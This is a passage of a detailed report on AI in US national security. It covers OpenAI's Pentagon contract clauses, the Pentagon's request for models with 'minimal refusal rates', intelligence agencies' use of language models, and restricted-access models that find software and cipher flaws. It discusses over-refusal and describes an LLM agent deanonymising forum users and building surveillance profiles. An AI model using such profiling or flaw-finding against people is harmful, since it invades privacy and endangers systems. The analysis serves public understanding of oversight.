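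The contract papers support part of OpenAI's account. An amendment of 27 February lets the company place engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. The engineers are there to help the military use the model, so they would be reporting on the colleagues they serve. The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders can't tell what the engineers may report to OpenAI. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but this may not be significant because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

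OpenAI's control over its filters may also conflict with NSPM-11, a later memorandum under which no company may have the ability to disable or degrade a system the military depends on. Google's agreement to adjust its filters on request fits the memorandum much better. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since renegotiated OpenAI's terms.

### What a clause adds when it repeats the law

OpenAI's published clause on weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. It forbids nothing that was previously allowed, but it does give OpenAI a remedy, since the company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. That could matter for secret surveillance, because people who do not know they are being watched can hardly sue. But OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, then either persuade the Pentagon's lawyers or a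 court that the use was unlawful, or walk away and risk being treated as Anthropic was.

A clause can also preserve an old rule after the government changes it. OpenAI says its contract does this by referring to the laws and policies "as they exist today", but the published wording only partly supports the claim. The sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy". If a revised directive dropped a requirement for human control, the Pentagon could argue that the contract no longer required it either. The surveillance clause cites laws such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but Congress has amended that act many times, and the year is part of its usual name and does not show which version applies. OpenAI published only excerpts, so another part of the contract may settle the point.

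The added clause on purchased data is the best example of one that goes beyond the law, because US law leaves agencies considerable freedom to buy such data. OpenAI obtained it in only a few days. The Pentagon was evidently willing to accept at least one limit beyond the law from a supplier it wanted to keep, even while punishing Anthropic for insisting on two.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

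In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported on P00003, an update to the 2025 agreement. The article quotes the document's list of what OpenAI had to deliver, including work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day.

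The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but did not say when.

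Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to it, had rejected the Pentagon's draft and had signed a contract without it. The Pentagon denied only that the phrase appears in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if the two sides had signed the wording on 6 February and replaced it on 27 February. The later amendment has a section under the same heading, but the section's text is redacted. Evans's explanation is plausible, since agencies do release wrong versions by mistake. Publishing the signed P00003 would settle the matter.

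The Pentagon had an understandable reason to want models that refuse fewer requests. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, a sensible restriction for the public that makes it useless to a targeting officer for this task. Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a military doctor may need to know within minutes how a nerve agent affects the body.

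Trained refusals matter to a supplier because they still work on networks it cannot monitor. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". She also objects to companies setting guardrails for warfare, because she considers that a state's obligation, so it would not be enough for her if OpenAI kept its refusals.

The phrase could describe either a better model or an unrestricted one. Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests, 20 of which break the contract, and it refuses 15 of those 20 along with 45 legitimate ones. Its refusal rate is 6%. Training that removed only the 45 mistakes would lower the rate to 1.5% and benefit both sides. But a model that refused nothing would have a rate of 0%, which would look even better. A useful contract would therefore require separate measures of wrongful refusals and missed violations, and the two sides would have to agree on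 what counts as a violation.

### Dependence on one supplier, and on several

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He said US forces would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind its rivals. A sole supplier also has more power in negotiations, and a fault or an outage affects every user at once. Removing Claude took seven months, so the military might have to live with such a problem for about that long.

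With several suppliers, the Pentagon can compare models and move work when a model fails or a company changes its terms. Officials have sought more suppliers. Generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies after Anthropic's removal, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026).

A second contract is only useful as a backup if the other model is already authorised for the same network and works with the same software. Staff may have to rewrite and retest instructions tuned for one model before using them with another. Every additional model needs its own testing, and one that works well for summaries may fail at planning. The military also still reaches its models through a few shared systems, so having three models would not help if Maven or the cloud it runs on failed.

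Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, argues that this mutual dependence moves power from the state to a handful of companies. On contract terms, the events of 2026 are mostly evidence against this. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and its rivals accepted similar ones within weeks. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did so too, according to Fortune (2026). The more suppliers the Pentagon has, the less any one of them can insist on. Seng's argument is stronger for the companies as a group, because the Pentagon cannot build a frontier model itself and now relies on them for advice about what to buy and what might go wrong.

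### Why the terms came out through a lawsuit

The Pentagon announced the 2025 awards but did not publish the contracts. The Intercept obtained them with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government redacted some passages, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The type of contract, called an "other transaction", may also limit what the public can learn. Poulson, an independent journalist, describes the public transparency of these agreements as "crumbling". He also reported a separate $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command.

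Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A description of what a model does for a submarine crew could help an enemy, and a price list could help a competitor. Those reasons apply much less to clauses that limit what the government may do with a model, and OpenAI published several such clauses from its own contract the day after signing. But readers of those excerpts depend on the company's choice of what to publish. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI could clarify its terms only by releasing the contract.

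## Intelligence agencies: analysing reports and searching data about people

OpenAI says its Pentagon contract does not cover intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), but those agencies are adopting language models too. Their analysts use the models to turn raw reports into assessments for officials. The models can also search and connect records about people, including a country's own residents, and US law limits this less than many people assume.

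### What the agencies have disclosed

Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Ellis's quoted words by describing the report as written without humans. The report's subject isn't public, and neither is whether an analyst checked it before anyone relied on it.

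Ellis also plans to build AI "coworkers" into the CIA's analysis software. They would draft key judgements, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's professional standards and flag trends for analysts to review. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, but said the tools "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was building a similar platform in August, GovCIO Media & Research reported in *DOW CDAO*. The platform relies on retrieval, in which software searches internal documents for relevant passages and a language model bases its answer on them. A "ChatDIA Gateway" will let staff deploy and manage different AI tools.

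A 2019 DIA project shows the appeal of such software. The agency asked a small AI company to map fentanyl distribution networks from open sources. According to Reason, the company's software identified 100% more companies and 400% more people as engaged in illicit activity than older methods had. Those percentages count leads and would be just as high if many of the people were innocent, so they are weak evidence of accuracy.

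The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, is best known in this field for its part in Maven. Much less is public about how the NSA uses language models on the calls and messages it intercepts. British agencies have also disclosed little, though Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024.

### One assessment, from intercept to reader

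US analysts work under standards that Congress called for in a law passed after the intelligence failures over the 11 September attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. McMahon (2024) traces how that law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also fixes the meaning of probability words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. A companion directive, 206, requires analysts to cite their sources.

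Suppose analysts have to judge whether a foreign government is about to ship missiles to a militia. They have thousands of intercepted calls, an informant's report, satellite pictures of a port and some news articles.

When a model translates recorded calls, it can remove a speaker's doubt before an analyst sees the text. For example, a port official might say the cargo "should leave on Thursday, if they fix the crane", which the model translates as "the cargo leaves on Thursday". A reviewer who compares the finished assessment only with the English translation won't find the mistake, because finding it requires going back to the recording.

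The model then sorts the calls and passes the 50 it ranks as most relevant to an analyst. It might rank a complaint about the broken crane as routine and leave it out. Directive 203 requires assessments to draw on all available sources, but an analyst can't weigh a call they never saw. One remedy is to have a person read a random sample of the calls the model rejected.

Next, the model summarises what is left. Its summary omits that the informant heard about the shipment second-hand. One news article quotes an unnamed official who had read the informant's report, so the article only repeats the informant's claim. If the model counts the informant and the article as two sources, it will make a rumour look confirmed. Human analysts make this mistake too, and the rule on describing sources exists partly to catch it, but a model can repeat the mistake in hundreds of summaries a day.

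Then the model drafts a judgement that the government will "very likely" ship the missiles, with a report number as its source. Language models sometimes invent references. Retrieval makes this easier to catch, because ordinary software can check whether a report with that number exists. Checking that the report supports the judgement is harder. The probability needs a separate check, because the model may have written "very likely" only because the phrase is common in such documents, even if the evidence doesn't support a probability of at least 80%.

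A tool like the one Ellis described could help at this stage by flagging a missing citation or a vague probability. But a draft can meet every formal requirement and still rest on a bad translation. If the same model writes and checks the draft, it may well miss the same problem twice. The official who reads the one-page brief sees neither the recording nor the summaries, so a doubt left out at an earlier stage is unlikely to be raised again.

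ODNI has begun to address part of this with a standard on open-source and purchased information that includes instructions for citing AI-generated material, Federal News Network reported. The next analyst to see a label such as "summary by a language model of four reports" at least knows to open the four reports.

Major General Robert Kinney of the DIA reads the directives more strictly. He said the agency must be able to explain where information came from and how a model reached its answer, and that this has "held us back" from adopting some tools. Retrieval can meet the first requirement by linking each claim to a document, but no current method can reliably explain how a model reached its answer. A model will give reasons if asked, but they may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

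Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argued at the same event that people cannot update 1,000 targets a day by hand and that "automation is the only way forward". The Minab strike gives his argument some weight, since analysts there ran out of time to update old records. But his argument supports using software to find doubtful records more than it supports letting software decide what those records mean.

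### How separate records become a profile

The same ability to read and connect documents works on records about people. Consider a woman in Ohio whom nobody suspects of anything.

An intelligence agency can buy location data that brokers gather from phone apps. Each point is tagged with an advertising ID instead of a name, but if a phone is at one house overnight and at a clinic during working hours, property records and a staff list are enough to identify its owner. Such patterns are highly distinctive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points in space and time singled out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

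Purchase records that match her address also show her medicines, books and donations. A model can link the forum account she keeps under a false name to her through her job, town and writing style. If she has a cousin abroad whom the NSA has targeted, the government may already hold her messages to him. The model then summarises all this in a page on her routine, health, opinions and contacts.

Each record may be lawful to hold, but together they reveal far more than any one of them. Some of the profile will also be guesswork, such as a line saying she "probably sympathises" with a protest group. Reason warns that people will struggle to challenge such inferences, or to have them deleted once several databases hold copies. The profile will also attribute a stranger's opinions to her if the forum account belongs to somebody else.

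Lermen and colleagues tested the linking step. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their LinkedIn pages, removed the identifying details and gave an agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had not tried to hide, so a careful anonymous user would be harder to find. The agent used the same clues a skilled investigator would, and differed mainly in its lower cost.

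Analysts' time used to limit surveillance. If an investigator takes four hours to link one account to a person, a million accounts would take four million hours, or more than 2,000 people working full-time for a year. At the prices in the experiment, the agent would cost $1 million to $4 million. An agency that can carry out only a few hundred investigations has to choose its subjects, and usually needs some reason to suspect them. If it could afford a million, it could start with the data and look for suspects in it.

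There is no public evidence that a US intelligence agency has used language models to profile ordinary residents on this scale. The calculation shows only that cost would no longer prevent it.

### False alarms in a search of everyone

Suppose an agency screened the whole US population, about 340 million people, for planned terrorist attacks. Assume that 3,400 of them, one in 100,000, are really planning one. Assume also that the screen is far more accurate than any likely to exist, flagging 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else.

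| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plotters | 3,366 | 34 |
| Everyone else | About 340,000 | About 339.7 million |

The screen classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, but only one in 102 of the roughly 343,000 people it flags is a plotter, because innocent people so heavily outnumber plotters. At four hours per name, it would take about 760 analysts a year to check everyone flagged, and 34 plotters would not be among them.

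A second screen with the same accuracy but different mistakes would cut the list to about 3,700 names, roughly nine in ten of them plotters. But a second model that reads the same profiles would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If a wrong link put a stranger's threats into the Ohio woman's profile, both models would flag her.

The same screen works well when investigators already have a lead. Among 1,000 contacts of a known group, of whom 100 are plotters, it would flag 99 plotters and about one innocent person. Lermen and colleagues say of their own method that most guesses are likely to be false when few true matches exist. This is a practical reason, apart from any legal one, to require some ground for suspicion before a search.

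### What US law permits

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct a search in a criminal investigation. Intelligence agencies obtain much of their data in ways where this rule does not apply or might not apply.

| Kind of record | How an agency gets it | A court's role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages of foreigners abroad, from US companies | Section 702 orders | Approves the procedures once a year, not each target or search |
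| Communications collected abroad | Executive Order 12333 | Generally none |
| Phone location demanded from a company | Usually a warrant | Approves the individual search |
| Location and purchase data from brokers | Purchase | None |
| Public posts | Copying from the web | None |

**Section 702** of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies make US companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). They may not target Americans this way, but they collect Americans' messages to and from the targets. Analysts can search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

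The programme's collection continues although its legal basis has lapsed. Congress passed short extensions in the spring but could not agree on reforms, and Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that the transition rules keep existing authorisations in force until they expire. The special court that supervises the programme had approved a new one-year authorisation on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. The Brennan Center points out that the court has upheld this kind of arrangement before, when it ordered Yahoo in 2008 to comply with a directive although the law behind it had expired.

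Without a new law, agencies will then generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages they collect from US companies. To get each order, they would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

Supporters of renewing FISA Section 702 hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil liberties groups oppose the plan. The question was still open on 18 November (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

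**Executive Order 12333**, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most collection abroad that FISA does not cover, such as tapping a cable outside the United States. This collection can also pick up Americans' messages, which agencies handle under procedures that the attorney general approves. A president can change the order without Congress. ODNI's yearly count of searches for Americans covers only Section 702 data, not data collected under the order.

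**Purchased data** gets even less court oversight, because brokers sell to the government as they would to any customer. ODNI issued a policy framework for such data in 2024, but it is an internal rule that ODNI can rewrite.

The **Fourth Amendment** may eventually change this. For decades, courts held that it did not protect records people shared with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for a week of phone location records. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, police looking for a bank robber had obtained up to two hours of location data from Google. The court held that this was a search, however short the period. It relied partly on an observation from earlier cases that long surveillance used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

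In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the police had demanded the data, so the court did not have to decide whether an agency may buy it. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for payment to remove a constitutional protection. They expect the government to keep making other arguments, such as that data tied to advertising IDs differs from data tied to phone numbers. In *Carpenter*, the court also expressly declined to consider techniques that involve foreign affairs or national security. Neither case settled whether combining records that an agency already holds is itself a search.

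### Whether the existing rules are enough

Supporters of the existing rules point mainly to how Section 702 has worked since Congress tightened it in 2024. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The Justice Department audits the searches every week, and agents face penalties for misconduct. A staff report from the government's privacy oversight board found that the FBI followed the search rules 98.5% of the time, as summarised in *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Almost two thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefs in 2025 contained Section 702 information, and searches for Americans had helped to stop threats to life and infrastructure. Officials argue that a warrant rule would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from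 following a hunch.

On this view, AI needs no special law, because a search is legally the same whether an analyst types it or an agent runs it, and software can record every step more faithfully than a person would. The Chatrie decision also suggests that judges can apply old principles to new technology.

Critics reply that lawmakers wrote the rules for a person who types in a name. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans rested partly on a similar argument. A dispute over an FBI search filter, a much simpler tool than a language model, supports the critics. The filter had a drop-down menu that let staff narrow search results to messages involving a particular person. The Justice Department later decided that each selection was a new search, which could be subject to the stricter rules for Americans, and the FBI switched the filter off. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan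 Center told Congress in January that nobody had tracked or audited these searches, so the number involving Americans is unknown (Goitein, 2026). The 98.5% figure is much less reassuring if it excludes these searches.

In March the surveillance court objected to similar filters at several agencies, including the NSA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). It reportedly held that narrowing results to an American's messages turns a search about a foreigner into a search about an American.

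A language model would make that line much harder to enforce. Suppose an analyst asks, "Which of this target's contacts discussed chemicals?" The question names no American, but the answer may consist entirely of Americans' messages. Under the court's reported reasoning, the stricter rules should apply. An AI agent might also run hundreds of searches to answer one question. Unless the agency records each one, a low yearly total of searches could hide a large increase in how many Americans' messages its software reads.

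The critics have the better argument about purchased data and combining records. The rules for Section 702 govern one database, and no court reviews the profile an agency creates by combining that database with data from a broker. The defenders have a stronger case about Section 702 itself, where Congress, the Justice Department and a court have all changed how agencies search, though they sometimes noticed problems years late.

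A warrant rule for Section 702 searches would protect the Ohio woman's messages to her cousin, but not the location data, the purchases or the forum posts. The rule would not help her cousin, a foreigner abroad, because it would cover only searches for Americans. A separate bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would restrict what the government can buy from brokers.

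## Models that find security flaws: the NSA and the AI companies

The NSA intercepts messages and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. It enters foreign systems through flaws in software and encryption, and it has to find the same kinds of flaws in American systems before a rival does. A model that is good at finding flaws helps with both jobs. In 2026, private companies owned the best-known of these models, and they and the White House decided, largely in secret, who could use them.

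### One flaw, two uses

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software of a common office router. If the manufacturer learns of it, its engineers can write a patch. If only the NSA learns of it, the agency can use it to break into the network of a foreign ministry that has the same router, until someone fixes the flaw. A criminal could use it against a hospital. The model does the same work in each case, so a developer can't easily train it to help only defenders. Training it to refuse requests to find flaws would also hinder the manufacturer's engineers.

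A weakness in a cipher is harder to repair. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely over the internet, relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, no patch can remove it, and every browser, bank and satellite that uses the cipher has to switch to another one, which takes years. An intelligence agency can also store encrypted messages today and read them once it knows a shortcut, so switching later doesn't protect messages already sent.

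Governments had begun such a switch before 2026, because a large quantum computer could break the public-key ciphers now widely used. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics.

### Restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic withheld the first version of Mythos from the public in spring 2026 because it feared people would misuse the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. It gave access to vetted partners, including the NSA, through Project Glasswing, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The partners could then repair flaws before anyone else had a comparable model. When Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations, the White House objected, Westword reported.

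President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but by early May his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had already renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

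In June the administration went further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Mythos. The company said it could comply only by cutting off every customer. Parts of the NSA then lost access to the newest version, Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions.

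Defense One reports that officials told the New York Times the NSA was testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and testing its ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The testing continued while the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, was in court with Anthropic.

Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the NSA's director had said Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Social media users took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA, a misreading that SAN corrects. Warner's remark is weak evidence of what Mythos could do against a prepared opponent, because he was arguing for mandatory testing of new models and nobody has published which systems the NSA tested or how well they were defended.

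Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any company had given it an unreleased one. OpenAI adopted a restriction much like Anthropic's. It announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

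### A public order and a private framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the NSA's director decide, with advice from other officials, which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Both steps are voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

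By early August, officials had finished the framework for carrying out the order and gone through it with the companies. They decided not to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Smaller developers objected on commercial grounds that a company that knows the tests can prepare for them. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warned that officials might be deciding which companies got a head start. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued in September that Congress could hardly write rules for frontier models without seeing those the administration was already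 using.

A columnist for Semafor agreed that secret tests inspire little confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines that way. But he thought the government had little to hide yet, because methods for testing such models are about as mature as aviation was in the 1920s. His description of the science is fair, but immature methods are a poor reason for secrecy, since outside researchers can improve a crude test only if they can read it.

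According to Defense One, the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, a choice that secrecy also makes hard to assess. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, so a check before release would matter more for one than for a closed model, whose owner can add a filter afterwards.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The official who coordinates AI policy therefore also has an interest in how intelligence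 agencies can use the models.

### HAWK: a weakness found before anyone relied on the cipher

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported two results by Mythos Preview. The more serious one concerned HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before the model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

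Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore reduce that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The second result sped up an existing attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data and traffic. That version scrambles the data in seven rounds, while standard AES uses at least ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

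Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders could quickly trust the first finding because anyone can run the attack on a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. A claimed speed-up like the one against AES is harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof helps only if the theorem states the right thing. In remarks that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also welcomed the timing, because the world is choosing its new ciphers now and a weak candidate can still be dropped with little disruption.

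### The warnings of December and the reported request

On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed further discoveries, which affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

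Both could be true, because the NSA addressed its notice mainly to operators of classified and military networks, whose secrets may have to be protected for decades, while a bank mostly needs a payment to be safe on the day it is made. But nobody explained this at the time. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in security companies soared. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said they had no evidence of AI breaking modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

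On 3 December the New York Times reported that some weeks earlier the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work was to go to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

The two companies responded to the week's rumours in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had independently discovered that some cryptography in use online has weaknesses. These lie in the mathematics itself and do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. They are unrelated to the work on post-quantum mathematics that Anthropic published on 30 November. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not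 name any cipher. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

In the statement, the companies did not announce a pause or mention the request. They endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. However, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used ciphers. A small team could still work on the subject under those terms, which would come close to what the NSA reportedly wanted.

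VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added on 6 December that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause and wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA denied slowing AI two days later. The denial is compatible with a request limited to cryptography, which is a small part of AI research.

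### How the government decides to disclose or keep a flaw

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for security flaws they discover themselves. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The NSA runs the secretariat. Other agencies with a stake have five working days to agree or object. If the agencies can't settle a dispute, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the CIA, the Pentagon, Commerce and Homeland Security.

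The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and what intelligence it could yield. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and every year the board reviews the flaws it has not disclosed.

The NSA kept one Windows flaw secret for years, until hackers obtained its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. Criminals and states then used the tool, most notably in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020 the agency instead told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it. The intelligence director's office counted 39 disclosures in 2023, including ten flaws that agencies had first submitted in earlier years. The number of flaws kept is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies usually disclose the flaws they find.

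The charter governs government agencies, so it doesn't clearly bind a company that uses its own model to find a flaw first. If an NSA analyst finds the mistake in the office router with Mythos, the analyst's agency has to submit it, but if an Anthropic researcher finds it with the same model, the company can tell the manufacturer, tell the NSA, publish it or do nothing. Researchers customarily tell the manufacturer and give it time to write a patch, often 90 days, but no general US law requires that.

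If the company tells the NSA about an unpublished flaw, the agency arguably should submit it to the process. But the charter allows exceptions for agreements with private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, and the June order requires confidentiality protections when developers share models. The process also suits ciphers badly, because a mathematical weakness has no single manufacturer to notify. Under the charter, flaws in NSA-approved cryptography go to the NSA itself.

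The June order created a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to confirm software flaws and distribute patches. This could get many flaws repaired quickly. But the order doesn't mention the older process, and if a company reports a flaw, nothing in the order bars the NSA from using it before the patch is ready. A one-line rule against that would give companies a better reason to report flaws.

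The number of flaws could also be a problem. If models sent agencies 1,000 flaws a month, the secretariat would receive about 50 every working day, more than the government disclosed in all of 2023. A committee couldn't debate each one, so officials would need default rules, such as immediate disclosure for any product that American hospitals use.

### The case for secrecy and Goldwasser's reply

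Replacing a cipher takes years, and secrecy about its weakness protects the people who still use it during that time. Attackers who learn only that a weakness exists know that a search is worth the money, and the cipher's name would help them narrow it. This is a good reason to withhold methods. HAWK is not a counterexample, because nobody was relying on it yet.

The argument for a pause goes further and depends mostly on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause would mean fewer new discoveries to steal, and outsiders can't easily judge how well AI companies guard the ones they already have. The case for restricting the strongest models to vetted partners is similar: it gives defenders time to patch flaws before attackers have equal tools.

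Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner whose work helped to found modern cryptography, supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. She argues that people trust ciphers because experts have openly tried to break them for decades and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The AI companies that quote her also have a commercial interest in continuing their research.

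The disagreement depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal a weakness or to find it independently. The events of 2026 support Goldwasser's view, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months. Anyone with comparable models could presumably do the same, and a pause in San Francisco would delay the warning without delaying them. Without that warning, the companies themselves would still be planning to switch ciphers years from now. Tighter security around a small team that keeps working would address the fear of theft better than a pause.

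Another problem is that a team coordinating with the NSA would first reveal each weakness to an agency that also breaks codes. The NSA's public call to abandon the affected ciphers is decent evidence that it put defence first this time, because it can no longer use the weakness to read systems that switch. If it kept a weakness secret for its own use, outsiders would have no such statement to judge it by.

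### Who decides now, and what allies learn

| Decision | Who makes it | Authority | Can a company refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
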